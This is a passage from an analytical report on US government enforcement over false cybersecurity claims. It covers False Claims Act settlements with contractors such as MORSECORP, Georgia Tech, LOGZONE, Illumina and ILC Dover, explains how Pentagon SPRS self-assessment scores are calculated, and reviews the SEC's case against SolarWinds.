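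| Health Net and Centene, Feb 2025 | $11.25M | Scanning for and fixing flaws in a military health programme | None; government case | None reported |
| MORSECORP, Mar 2025 | $4.6M | NIST SP 800-171 controls and SPRS score | $851,000 | None reported |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4M | Security plan and controls for a development network | $1,512,000 | None reported |
| Hill ASC, July 2025 | At least $14.75M | Staff qualifications, and approval to sell cybersecurity services | No whistleblower named | None reported |
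| Illumina, July 2025 | $9.8M | Security of DNA sequencing machines | $1.9M | None alleged |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital, July 2025 | $1.75M | NIST SP 800-171 controls on an Air Force contract | None; companies disclosed it | Software firm in Egypt given access |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, Sept 2025 | $875,000 | Basic controls and SPRS score | $201,250 | None reported |
| Swiss Automation, Dec 2025 | $421,234 | Protection of drawings of military parts | $65,000 | None reported |
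| LOGZONE, mid-2026 | $507,144 | NIST SP 800-171 controls on two Navy contracts | None; government assessment | None reported |
| Honeywell Aerospace, Sept 2026 | $2.04M | NIST SP 800-171 controls on one network | $375,823 | None reported |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, Nov 2026 | $13M | Security plans and cloud storage | $2.35M | None reported |
| Johnson Controls, Nov 2026 | $5M | Protection of government information in building contracts | $850,000 | Breach in 2023, no known link |

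The 20 settlements since the launch total about $102 million. Most are hard to call "very hefty", since half were for $2.7 million or less and only four exceeded $10 million.

Growth has also been uneven. According to Mayer Brown, recoveries more than tripled in each of the two years to fiscal 2025. The fiscal 2026 settlements in the table, from Swiss Automation to Honeywell, total only about $3 million. Then, within two weeks in November 2026, ILC and Johnson Controls agreed to pay a combined $18 million. There are so few cases that one or two large ones can determine a year's total, so the totals are a poor measure of the department's enforcement effort.

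The department's shift away from relying on breaches seems clearer. Most of the settlements up to October 2024 followed a data exposure. For example, hackers had reached health insurance applications on Jelly Bean's site, and the rent-assistance site that Guidehouse and Nan McKay ran had exposed applicants' details online. None of the twelve settlements since February 2025 appears to rest on a break-in. Johnson Controls did suffer one, and it told people whose information was involved that it had cut off the intruder's access and publicly disclosed the incident in September 2023 (Johnson Controls, 2025). The breach falls within the years its settlement covers, but the allegations concern its contract duties from January 2018 to August 2025.

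If there is no breach, someone usually has to tell the government that a contractor's cybersecurity claims are untrue. Whistleblowers began 13 of the 20 cases, and many had been close to the problem. A former quality-control manager at the machining company Swiss Automation received $65,000, about 15 percent of the settlement, according to Mondaq. The relator in the MORSECORP case received $851,000, according to JD Supra's *Cybersecurity Failures Lead to False Claims Act Case Against Government Contractor*. Former Johnson Controls employee Kelly Vance is to receive $850,000, according to AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026). Most whistleblowers' shares were between 15 and 20 percent, in the lower half of the range for cases the government takes over.

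The government can also find problems without an insider, by conducting its own assessments, if the assessor has access to the company's systems. National Law Review's *Cybersecurity Noncompliance Just Triggered Another False Claims Act Settlement* (2026) reports that the Defense Contract Management Agency, which oversees Pentagon contracts, assessed the Navy contractor LOGZONE and found its security far below the standard. The Justice Department alleged that LOGZONE's controls had been incomplete from May 2021 to March 2025.

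### Illumina: selling a product with known flaws

Illumina makes machines that read DNA and RNA. Its case concerned a product the government bought, rather than a network on which a contractor kept government data, as in Aerojet's case. The Justice Department's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* alleges that between February 2016 and September 2023, Illumina sold agencies machines whose software had security vulnerabilities, without an adequate programme for finding and fixing them. The company allegedly gave its product-security staff too few resources and failed to correct design features that created the vulnerabilities. The government also alleged that Illumina falsely claimed the software met standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

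Erica Lenore, a former director at Illumina responsible for products already on the market, filed the suit on 8 September 2023. According to Hogan Lovells, her complaint listed the Justice Department, the Pentagon, NASA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Agriculture among the buyers. The complaint relied on the Food and Drug Administration's quality rules for medical devices. Mayer Brown thinks the case could lead to FCA enforcement of the agency's newer cybersecurity rules.

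The government's case against Illumina involved two theories of falsity. Under the first, if Illumina stated that its software met a standard and knew that it did not, the statement itself was false. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc* (2025) quotes the second, broader theory from the settlement agreement. The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false because it had knowingly failed to build security into its design, development and monitoring, "regardless of whether any cybersecurity breaches occurred". Because an invoice for a sequencing machine might not mention security, the government would have needed to show that the invoice was a half-truth, or that a contract term or earlier promise made it misleading, to win on the second theory.

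Illumina might also have had an argument on materiality. SecurityWeek reports that in 2023 the Food and Drug Administration and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, publicly warned that flaws in a component of several Illumina machines could allow remote hacking. If agencies kept buying the machines after the warnings, Illumina could have argued that they knew about the flaws and did not mind. The government would probably have answered, as Markus did successfully at an early stage, that a buyer who knows about one flaw does not necessarily know that the seller lacks a proper system for finding others.

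No judge ruled on any of this. Illumina denied the allegations and paid $9.8 million, of which Lenore received $1.9 million.

### Raytheon and Nightwing: a buyer inherits the problem

From August 2015 to June 2021, a Raytheon division called CODEX allegedly did defence work on a network that did not meet the government's security rules. The Record's *Defense contractors to pay $8.4 million* gives the division's full name as Cyber Offense & Defense Experts. The network held unclassified information, and the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* says that Raytheon and a subsidiary used it on 29 defence contracts and subcontracts.

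The main allegation was that the network had no system security plan, the document in which a contractor describes a system and explains how it meets each requirement. Without a plan, the contractor has no written basis for claiming that the network complies, though the network may still be hard to break into. The department also alleged breaches of the Pentagon's security clause and of a more basic clause that covers federal contractors generally.

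Branson Kenneth Fowler, a former director of engineering at Raytheon, sued in August 2021, according to Foley's *Another FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Reinforces the Enforcement Trend* (2025). The case was still unresolved in March 2024, when Raytheon's parent company, RTX, sold its cybersecurity and intelligence business, which became part of a new company, Nightwing. In May 2025, RTX and Nightwing agreed to pay $8.4 million without admitting wrongdoing. Fowler received $1,512,000.

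Nightwing had no part in the alleged violations, which ended almost three years before the sale. Brading writes in *Price of Fraud*, an account from the Air Force's investigators, that the government included Nightwing because it had inherited the business. The settlement described Nightwing as a "successor in liability". Under American law, a buyer can often take over a business's assets and leave its past liabilities with the seller, but there are exceptions, such as when the buyer agrees to assume the liabilities or merely continues the old business under a new name. Because Nightwing settled, no court decided whether an exception applied.

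A company can end up paying for a false assurance about security that another company made. A buyer who wants to avoid this has to ask for the evidence behind the seller's past claims about its security and check whether they were true. Honeywell Aerospace settled about two months after it became a separate public company. According to the Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026), the allegations concerned one network that a business unit of its former parent had used between April 2020 and December 2023.

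A contractor's owner can also become liable through its own conduct. Gallant Capital Partners, a private equity firm, held a controlling interest in Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft. A Gallant employee allegedly directed Aero Turbine to give a software company in Egypt access to sensitive Air Force information. Gallant joined the settlement because of this alleged involvement.

### ILC Dover and the claim of a record

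In November 2026, ILC Dover and its sister company ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle government allegations about their contracts with the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The companies allegedly billed for work between 2018 and 2024 while knowing that they had not met the contracts' security requirements. For example, ILC allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards and failed to write and update a security plan for each system that needed one (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*).

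The whistleblower was Philip Root, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million, or 18 percent. Markus had held a similar post at Aerojet. A security director knows both what the systems do and what the contracts require, and usually sees any gap between them first.

The industrial manufacturer Ingersoll Rand bought ILC Dover in June 2024. A spokesperson told Starks that Ingersoll Rand learned of the matter after the purchase, acted promptly, and had ILC in compliance by October 2024. The company settled without admitting liability. If the spokesperson's account is right, the new owner fixed in about four months what ILC had allegedly left undone for six years. This suggests that the requirements could be met, although Ingersoll Rand may have had more money and staff for the work.

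Root's lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative called the settlement a record in their headline, *ILC Dover Agrees to Pay Record High $13 Million* (2026). Smoak (2026), writing for another law firm that represents whistleblowers, called it the largest of the department's cybersecurity fraud settlements over the past two years in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*. Starks wrote more cautiously that it was one of the bigger ones.

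ILC's settlement is the largest in the table for a case purely about a contractor's own security, but not the largest for a cybersecurity case as the Justice Department seems to define one. In July 2025 the IT contractor Hill ASC agreed to a larger settlement of at least $14.75 million, partly over allegations that it had billed agencies for specialised cybersecurity services without passing the technical evaluation required to sell them. The other allegations concerned unqualified staff and improper charges. One could reasonably leave Hill out of a list of cybersecurity cases for that reason, and whistleblower.law's total of roughly $75 million up to the Georgia Tech settlement appears to do so. The Justice Department appears to include Hill, because the other eight fiscal 2025 settlements in the table add up to only about $38 million, and the department's figure of over $52 million makes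 sense only with Hill added.

### Multiples and discounts

The FCA provides for triple damages, but the department usually settles for less. Settlement agreements tend to state how much of the payment is restitution, partly because this affects how the payment is taxed. Dividing the total by the restitution shows roughly how much the department multiplied its loss estimate.

Raytheon and Nightwing paid $8.4 million, including $4.2 million in restitution, for a multiple of two. Brading describes the other half as interest, but this looks like a mistake. Mintz's *Cybersecurity-Related Enforcement Under the False Claims Act in 2025* (2026) gives double the loss as the usual settlement figure. Illumina paid $9.8 million, including $4.3 million in restitution, for a multiple of about 2.3. Mintz suggests that the department may have seen Illumina's failures as particularly serious. That is possible,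 but both sides negotiated the amount, and one slightly high multiple is weak evidence of the department's view.

Aero Turbine and Gallant settled for about 1.5 times the government's loss. The Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* credits them with significant cooperation. Aero Turbine had reported itself in two written disclosures and fixed the problems promptly. The companies also identified the people involved and told the government where each fact had come from. At that multiple, the $1.75 million payment implies a loss of about $1.17 million. Paying the usual double would have cost about $2.33 million, so cooperation saved them about $580,000. If they had lost in court, triple damages would have cost about $3.5 million before penalties.

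The discount saves money, but a company has to weigh that saving against the chance of never being caught. Even a company that knows about the discount might well prefer to fix the problem quietly if it expects no insider to report it.

These figures do not show how to value missing security when the product works, a question the Aerojet judge left to the jury. Raytheon's $4.2 million in restitution averages about $145,000 for each of the 29 contracts, but the department's announcement does not explain how the total was calculated. It would therefore be of little help to a court that had to value a missing security plan.

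### What the settlements can prove

No court has found any company in the table liable for the conduct it settled. Only the Aerojet case reached trial, and Markus litigated it without the government. The department usually announces a case and its settlement together.

Georgia Tech was an exception, because the Justice Department took over the case and litigated in public. The university's research arm argued that the Pentagon's security rules did not cover "fundamental research", which broadly means academic research intended for publication. Mintz notes that the parties settled while the motion to dismiss was pending, so the judge never ruled on the question, though other universities would have liked an answer.

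Both sides have reasons to avoid a verdict. A company that loses could owe far more than it would pay in a settlement, while the department risks a ruling that a common security requirement is immaterial or that the government lost nothing. A settlement lets the department collect some money and move on to the next case, but it leaves the difficult legal questions unresolved.

A settlement without admission proves only that the government made certain allegations and the company preferred paying to fighting them, not that the company lied or even that its security was poor. Swiss Automation agreed to pay $421,234, an amount a contractor might pay because defending itself would cost more. The Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* refers to inadequate security for drawings of parts. According to Mondaq, the agreement did not identify any missing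 control, so an outsider cannot judge how serious the alleged failure was.

MORSECORP admitted facts as part of its settlement, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. An admission of specific facts is much stronger evidence than a payment accompanied by a denial, such as Illumina's, though a company can admit facts without admitting fraud.

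The settlements are good evidence that the department reads the law as letting it pursue a false assurance about security even when no breach occurred, and against a university or a parts supplier as well as a large contractor. They are not binding precedent, and a company with enough money and patience could still ask a judge to reject that reading.

### A criminal case

The FCA imposes no prison sentences, but lying to the government about security can also be a crime. In December 2025, a federal grand jury in Washington indicted a former senior manager at a government contractor for major government fraud, wire fraud and obstructing federal audits. Wire fraud alone carries a maximum sentence of 20 years.

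The case concerns a cloud platform used by the Army and other government customers. Such platforms generally have to meet the requirements of FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. According to Mintz's description of the indictment, the manager falsely represented that the platform had the required security controls, hid its failure to comply, and obstructed the federal auditors. To convict, prosecutors must prove these allegations beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies under the FCA.

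The charge of obstructing auditors is especially relevant to the reliability of security claims. Under FedRAMP, outside assessors examine a service before the government approves it. If the allegations are true, a manager was able to mislead those assessors. Assessors see the systems and documents that a company makes available, so an insider may be the only person who knows what is missing.

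## False self-assessment scores: MORSECORP, Georgia Tech and LOGZONE

Since 30 November 2020, defence contractors that hold sensitive information have had to give the Pentagon a score measuring how much of NIST SP 800-171 they have implemented. They post it in a database, the Supplier Performance Risk System, so contractors call it an SPRS score.

Three of the settlements involve scores that were allegedly very inaccurate. The defence contractor MORSECORP reported 104 out of 110, but a consultant later calculated minus 142. LOGZONE reported a perfect 110, but government assessors calculated minus 170. Georgia Tech reported 98 for a campus-wide system that, according to the Justice Department, did not exist.

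### How the score works

The starting score of 110 matches the number of requirements in NIST SP 800-171, but the deduction for an unmet requirement depends on how dangerous the gap is. Under the Pentagon's scoring method, included in full in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice*, the deduction is five points if the gap could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of sensitive data, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect.

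Under this method, a contractor can lose five points on each of 44 requirements, three on each of 14 and one on each of 51. The remaining requirement, a written system security plan, has no point value because nobody can calculate a score without one. A contractor that had a plan but met none of the other requirements would lose 313 points and score minus 203, the lowest possible.

Suppose the hypothetical company Tarn fails to meet four requirements:

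| Unmet requirement | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | 5 |
| Regular scans for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Encryption of sensitive data on mobile devices | 3 |
| A limit on failed login attempts | 1 |

Tarn loses 14 points and should report 96. It gets no credit for the staff who use multi-factor authentication. The method gives partial credit when administrators and remote users have it and ordinary users do not, but Tarn's gap is among the engineers who run its servers. Tarn also needs a plan of action for fixing each gap. The plan earns no points, but without one Tarn would lose three more and score 93.

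Partial work on most other requirements also earns no credit, so a company that has started on many requirements but finished few can have a very low score.

The Pentagon assigns "Low" confidence to a score that a contractor calculates for itself. Its own staff can carry out a Medium assessment, in which they review the contractor's security plan, or a High assessment, in which they also examine evidence and ask for demonstrations. But the Department of Justice's *United States' Complaint-in-Intervention* (2024) against Georgia Tech quotes the Pentagon's acknowledgement in 2020 that it could not inspect roughly 220,000 contractors on site every three years.

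### MORSECORP: a correction eleven months late

MORSECORP is a private company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts. It admitted the facts about its scores. The dates below come from the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 January 2021 | MORSECORP reports a score of 104 |
| 2 May 2022 | It hires a consultant to look for gaps in its security |
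| 27 July 2022 | The consultant reports a score of minus 142 |
| 19 January 2023 | Kevin Berich files a qui tam suit |
| 9 March 2023 | The government serves a subpoena about the company's cybersecurity |
| 15 June 2023 | MORSECORP changes its reported score to 57 |
| October 2023 | It reports 82 |
| May 2024 | It reports 110 |

The original 104 could have been an honest mistake. MORSECORP did not admit that anyone knew the score was wrong in January 2021, and the agreement does not explain how the company calculated it. But the company admitted that it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until the day it submitted the score, so it can't have had much time to check the score against those plans.

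Under *SuperValu*, scienter depends on what a defendant believed when it submitted each claim. After the consultant's report of 27 July 2022, an honest mistake became a much less plausible explanation for MORSECORP's claims. The report therefore changed the company's legal position on every later invoice, even if its network had not changed. The government's allegations cover claims up to 28 February 2023, seven months after the report.

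The delay also kept the score of minus 142 from MORSECORP's customers. The database listed the company's score as 104 for almost eleven months, then changed directly to 57. Army and Air Force officials who relied on the database had no chance to decide whether to keep paying a contractor that had scored minus 142. This would have made it harder for MORSECORP to argue, as Aerojet had, that its customers knew about the problem and paid anyway.

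Although a company may reasonably need some time to check a consultant's result, MORSECORP did not change its score until three months after the subpoena, and by then it had a better one to report. Byers, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe the settlement as the first under the FCA based on a contractor's failure to reevaluate and promptly update its score after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

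The score of minus 142 probably made the network look worse than it was. The consultant found that MORSECORP had implemented about 22 percent of the controls, but some of the rest were partly in place. Of the 72 plans of action the consultant proposed, 28 concerned only documentation. Still, disagreement about partial credit or paperwork could hardly explain the difference between the six points lost at a score of 104 and the 252 MORSECORP had lost.

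MORSECORP also admitted that for more than four years it had used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the Pentagon's security requirements. The settlement does not indicate that anyone had compromised protected information (Foley & Lardner, 2025). The company agreed to pay $4.6 million, twice the $2.3 million in restitution, plus interest. It also agreed to pay $198,616 for Berich's legal costs.

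Worryingly, a company can create evidence against itself by checking its own security. If MORSECORP had never hired the consultant, it would not have had a report giving its score as minus 142. The FCA covers deliberate ignorance, but proving that managers avoided learning their score is harder than proving that they were told it. A contractor can largely protect itself by promptly posting the bad score, though it then risks losing business to competitors that have not checked as carefully.

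### Georgia Tech: no antivirus in a cybersecurity lab

Georgia Tech's Astrolavos Lab researches cybersecurity, including how to identify who is behind an attack. The case concerned two of the lab's contracts, one signed with the Air Force in 2016 and a 2022 contract with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The government had paid about $31 million under these contracts when it filed its complaint in August 2024. The complaint quotes emails and sworn testimony from university staff, but the government chose the quotations and no court has evaluated them.

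The Department of Justice alleged that the lab did not systematically install, update or run antivirus software until December 2021. The lab's head of IT testified that he had assumed the university's network checked for viruses, and later learned that it did not. When a compliance employee suggested antivirus software in November 2019, the lab's director replied that it was "a nonstarter". The employee testified that his team, under pressure from university leaders, then let the lab rely on other measures, such as the network firewall. Former employees said researchers who brought in large contracts were like "star quarterbacks" and had the power to resist security rules.

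Christopher Craig and Kyle Koza, who worked on the university's cybersecurity team, learned about the missing software in late 2021 and reported it internally. The manager who oversaw government contracts stopped billing on the Air Force contract and wrote that invoices sent during a known violation "could be considered a false claim". The lab installed the software within days.

By April 2022, the lab had fixed the problem, and the university might have argued that it believed it could bill again. But that month its research arm billed the government $265,490.51 for work done the previous July and August, when the lab allegedly still had no antivirus protection. This invoice may be some of the government's best evidence of scienter, because the manager had already described the danger in writing.

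### A score for a model laboratory

Georgia Tech's research arm reported its score of 98 on 3 December 2020, three days after the reporting rule took effect. The database entry described the scope as "enterprise" and named a security plan for the campus. But the university had hundreds of separate IT systems, and the head of its compliance team testified that calculating a single score for all of them was "beyond impossible".

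His team had instead written a model plan showing how a lab could comply if it used all of the university's standard security tools. The team scored this model, which he described in testimony as a kind of "fictitious environment". A former head of information security testified that practically every lab's real plan differed from it. The manager who later stopped the billing testified that she had warned colleagues the government would think 98 was the university's overall score.

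The team may have calculated the score correctly for the model. The alleged falsehood was the claim that the score described a real system. The Astrolavos Lab had no score of its own, but a lab that failed the requirements to install protection against malicious code, update it and run scans would have scored below 98. The first two requirements are worth five points each and the third is worth three, so a lab that met all the others would have scored 97. It could have scored higher if the Pentagon had approved an alternative to antivirus software, but the government alleged that nobody had asked for one.

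### Georgia Tech's defences

In October 2024, Georgia Tech and its research arm asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Crowell & Moring's *From Yellow Jackets to Red Flags* (2025), they argued that the work was "fundamental research" and did not involve the sensitive information that the Pentagon's rules protect, so the lab had broken no security requirement and did not need a score.

The government had evidence against this defence. The lab's director had written that some of his Air Force slides were so restricted that he would not email them. As the Air Force contract was ending, the head of IT listed eight machines that held controlled information and needed wiping. The DARPA contract originally covered only fundamental research, but within about a month the parties amended it to add other work and the security clauses. Because the judge had to accept these allegations as true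 at this stage, the defence might have had a better chance later in the case.

The defendants' second argument was that the invoices did not expressly certify compliance with the security rules and made no specific representations about the goods or services. Each invoice certified that the payment or amount claimed was in accordance with the application and award documents, but none mentioned cybersecurity. The argument about specific representations raised a question that the Supreme Court had left open in *Escobar*. The government's fraudulent inducement theory for the DARPA contract did not depend on the invoices.

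The defendants also denied that the score was material. They argued that the Pentagon had never asked them to verify it or questioned them about the lab's controls, and that it had kept paying after learning of the alleged violations. The complaint partly supports their argument about payment. Craig and Koza sued in 2022, yet DARPA paid all 14 invoices that the research arm submitted up to April 2024. DARPA did not demand that the university fix the alleged problems until August 2024, two weeks before the government filed its complaint. The Justice Department could have replied, as it did in the Aerojet case, that officials who hear an accusation do not yet know whether it is true.

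The reporting rule also required contractors to have a current score but set no minimum. If an honest 60 would have made Georgia Tech just as eligible as a false 98, it is less clear that the difference mattered to the buyer. The government had a stronger argument that the lab had no score at all, because a contracting officer could not award the work without a current score for each relevant system.

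The absence of a known breach was more useful for disputing damages than for defending against the fraud claim. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data from the lab, but it did allege that the lab had failed to monitor for breaches, which would make the absence of a known theft weaker evidence that none had occurred. The government also claimed that the research it had bought was of "diminished or no value" because the lab had stored it insecurely, an argument similar to the one about storage in Aerojet.

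The case settled before the court ruled on any of these arguments. After mediation, the parties reported a tentative agreement to the court on 28 May 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Tech, Justice Department Finalize Fraud Settlement* (2025). The judge administratively closed the case in August without ruling on the merits, and the Justice Department announced the final settlement on 30 September. Georgia Tech denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

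### Why Georgia Tech paid so little

Half of the $875,000 settlement was restitution. That $437,500 is about 1.4 percent of what the government had paid under the two contracts. The Justice Department did not explain the amount, according to Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025).

Crowell & Moring suggests that the contracts were fairly small, that the motion to dismiss put the complaint at some risk, and that the lack of a breach made damages harder to show. The firm advises contractors, so it has some interest in presenting litigation as worthwhile. Contract size alone is also a weak explanation, since LOGZONE had much smaller contracts and paid back a far larger share of their value.

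The risk of losing seems to explain more. A ruling that the security rules did not cover this kind of research could have weakened the government's position against other universities. Julie Bracker, the lawyer for Craig and Koza, told Report on Research Compliance that her firm had more than a dozen other cybersecurity cases under seal. The department may have accepted a small payment partly to avoid such a ruling, though nobody involved has said so.

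### LOGZONE: from 110 to minus 170

LOGZONE provided logistics and property services to a Navy oceanographic command at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. It reported a perfect self-assessment score on 13 October 2021. The Pentagon's assessors completed a Medium assessment on 2 February 2024 and gave the company a score of minus 170, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE. A clause in the company's contracts, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), required it to give the assessors access to its facilities, systems and staff if necessary.

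A score of minus 170 is 33 points above the lowest possible score. LOGZONE had therefore met at most 34 of the 110 requirements, which would be 33 worth one point each plus the security plan, which carries no points.

Because this was a Medium assessment, the assessors would mainly have reviewed LOGZONE's own security plan, without testing its systems. They could have deducted points for a control that existed but was badly described, or given points for one that was described but did not work. The Pentagon's method gives a contractor 14 business days to send more evidence or dispute the findings, so LOGZONE had a chance to correct any mistaken deductions.

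The perfect score could have helped LOGZONE win its second Navy contract, in November 2022, but not its first, which the Navy had awarded more than six months before the score. The Department of Justice based its formal claims on LOGZONE's billing rather than the score. It alleged that the company had billed the Navy from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it had not met the security requirements.

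The last of those invoices came 13 months after government assessors had calculated a score of minus 170. The Navy kept paying, which could have given LOGZONE a strong argument under *Escobar* that the requirements were not material. That argument would have depended largely on whether the officials who approved the payments knew about the assessment. The Pentagon's method calls for posting such results in the same database as self-reported scores, so the officials could at least have looked up the score.

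No court considered that argument. LOGZONE settled without admitting liability (DefenseScoop, 2026). Restitution was $253,572, which was half of the settlement and about 37 percent of the $682,193 the company had received under the two contracts. The agreement does not explain how the government arrived at that share, or why it was so much higher than Georgia Tech's 1.4 percent.

### What a number adds, and what CMMC was meant to add

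A numerical score makes a false statement easier to prove. If a contractor claims to have "adequate security", its lawyers can argue about what the phrase means. An SPRS score has a date, a stated scope and published scoring rules, so someone with access to the systems can reassess the same 110 requirements and recalculate it. Honest assessors may differ by a few points, but not by the 246 points that separated MORSECORP's two scores.

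Recalculating a score has limits. The database holds only the total, so an outsider can't tell which requirements a contractor claimed to meet. Georgia Tech's score of 98 shows that someone also has to check whether the score describes the right system. A wrong score also doesn't establish that the contractor knew it was wrong or that the government would have acted differently. The dates in MORSECORP's settlement and the emails in Georgia Tech's case are more useful than recalculation on those two points.

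The Pentagon designed its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme to reduce its reliance on self-assessment, and for some contracts an outside assessor has to certify the contractor. The programme's second level uses the same deductions of one, three and five points, according to eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* (2026).

A senior official at the contractor must also affirm, by name, that the company complies, after an assessment and every year afterwards. If the affirmation turns out to be false, investigators can ask that official what they knew and what they checked. A yearly affirmation would have made it harder for MORSECORP to leave its score of 104 in the database without anyone vouching for it again.

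The first phase began on 10 November 2025 and relies mainly on self-assessments, with affirmations, according to *Phased Implementation of CMMC Requirements Has Begun!* (2025) from the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself. The second phase was due a year later. Cullinan explains that it would have added outside certification at the second level in all applicable contracts.

On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second phase before it took effect, aiming to make the programme less bureaucratic and easier for smaller companies to join. Steptoe reports that the department also paused later stages and began a 60-day review. The suspension did not change contractors' existing security duties. They still had to assess themselves and could still face an FCA suit over a false score, but most no longer had a deadline for an outsider to check it.

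## The SEC's case against SolarWinds

The software company SolarWinds described its own security on a public web page, the Security Statement, whereas an SPRS score goes into a Pentagon database mainly for contracting officers to read. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, alleging that the page and many other public statements had deceived investors. A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024, and the SEC abandoned the rest in November 2025 without having proved that SolarWinds had lied. In the 2024 ruling, though, the judge examined the company's statements about cybersecurity and explained which could be securities fraud.

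### Sunburst and the lawsuit

SolarWinds, based in Austin, Texas, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an Orion update, which gave them a possible way into the networks of thousands of customers. Many experts attribute the attack, known as Sunburst, to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The security firm FireEye, one of the victims, found the code and told SolarWinds about it on 12 December 2020. SolarWinds announced the attack two days later. According to the SEC, the company's shares fell by about a quarter over the next two days.

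The SEC alleged that the hackers had entered SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, through the virtual private network (VPN) that employees used to work remotely. Two customers noticed suspicious activity involving Orion before FireEye did. The US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, noticed it in mid-2020, and the security company Palo Alto Networks noticed it that October. SolarWinds investigated both reports but didn't find the malicious code. According to the SEC, a SolarWinds employee told Palo Alto that the company had seen nothing similar before, then admitted to a colleague that this was a lie.

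The two sides later argued over whether the October incident had happened during a "red team" exercise, in which testers attack a network to find its weaknesses. MLex's *US SEC defends fraud claims against SolarWinds* (2024) quotes the SEC's reply that its allegations were "well-grounded in facts uncovered during the SEC's investigation".

The SEC filed its complaint on 30 October 2023 and amended it on 16 February 2024. *Defendant Name*, NYU SEED's database record of the case, lists allegations of fraud under Rule 10b-5 and Section 17(a), misleading reports to the SEC, and failures in two kinds of internal controls. The SEC sought financial penalties and an order barring Brown from serving as an officer or director of a public company.

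The SEC had never before brought intentional fraud charges over cybersecurity disclosures, according to *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, a memo by Paul, Weiss, a law firm that represented some of SolarWinds' supporters in court. Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues add in *SolarWinds Dismissed* that the SEC had never brought a cybersecurity case against a company's chief information security officer. Brown took that title only in 2021, but he had already run security at SolarWinds for years.

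### The Security Statement and the internal evidence

SolarWinds posted the Security Statement while it was privately owned, nearly a year before it offered shares to the public in October 2018, and left it up afterwards. The SEC challenged the statement's claims on five subjects. The right-hand column lists allegations, not findings.

| Subject | What SolarWinds wrote | Internal evidence the SEC cited |
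|---|---|---|
| Access controls | Staff got access according to their role, and only as much as they needed | A 2018 warning about the VPN, and slides in which Brown called access to critical systems inappropriate |
| Passwords | The company enforced complex passwords with letters and numbers | The password "solarwinds123" on a server for software downloads |
| Secure development | Developers followed a defined method that included security testing | A January 2018 email acknowledging that the company did not do some of this |
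| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | The company followed it | A 2019 review that found only 21 of 325 controls from another federal list in place |
| Monitoring | The company monitored its servers for threats | A warning that an intruder could go unnoticed |

The evidence on access controls was probably the strongest. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown* quotes a 2018 presentation, shared with Brown and others, in which a SolarWinds engineer warned that the remote-access set-up was "not very secure" and that someone exploiting it could "basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". If the SEC was right about how the hackers got in, the engineer had described their route months before they used it. The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) also alleges a "persistent, years-long failure to remedy access control problems".

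In November 2019, an outside researcher told SolarWinds that the password "solarwinds123" was publicly visible online. The password contains letters and numbers, so it fits the web page's description if read very literally, though few people would call it complex. To show that the page was false, the SEC needed evidence of a pattern, not just one password. It alleged that SolarWinds had repeatedly failed to enforce strong passwords across its systems.

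The SEC seems to have overstated its evidence on secure development. The *Complaint* says the January 2018 email to senior managers "bluntly admitted" that this part of the page was false. The email, quoted in the judge's opinion, is milder. Its author had heard that the company did not do some of the things on the page, and wrote that the company needed to improve and that teams would begin adopting the method during 2018. This is still awkward for SolarWinds, because managers learned that the page claimed too much and left it up. But the email came nine months before the October 2018 share offering, and the company's practices could have improved by then.

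The NIST allegation was the weakest. The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary guide that helps an organisation plan and rate its security. It has no pass mark, so a company that uses it and gives itself poor ratings can still truthfully say that it follows the framework. The 2019 review measured SolarWinds against a different and much longer NIST catalogue, as an early step towards FedRAMP approval to sell cloud services to federal agencies. Even so, a customer who read that SolarWinds "follows" a federal framework might well have assumed its security was good.

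### What the judge allowed

SolarWinds and Brown asked the court to dismiss the whole case. Judge Paul Engelmayer of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled on 18 July 2024. Like Shubb in the Aerojet case, he had to take the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage.

| What the SEC challenged | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security Statement | Could go ahead | The alleged practices contradicted specific claims about access and passwords |
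| Blog posts, podcasts and press releases | Dismissed | Puffery |
| Risk warning in filings for investors | Dismissed | It warned of serious attacks clearly enough |
| Filings of December 2020 | Dismissed | They fairly described an attack the company had just discovered |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law concerns financial accounting |
| Disclosure controls | Dismissed | Two misjudged incidents did not show a defective system |

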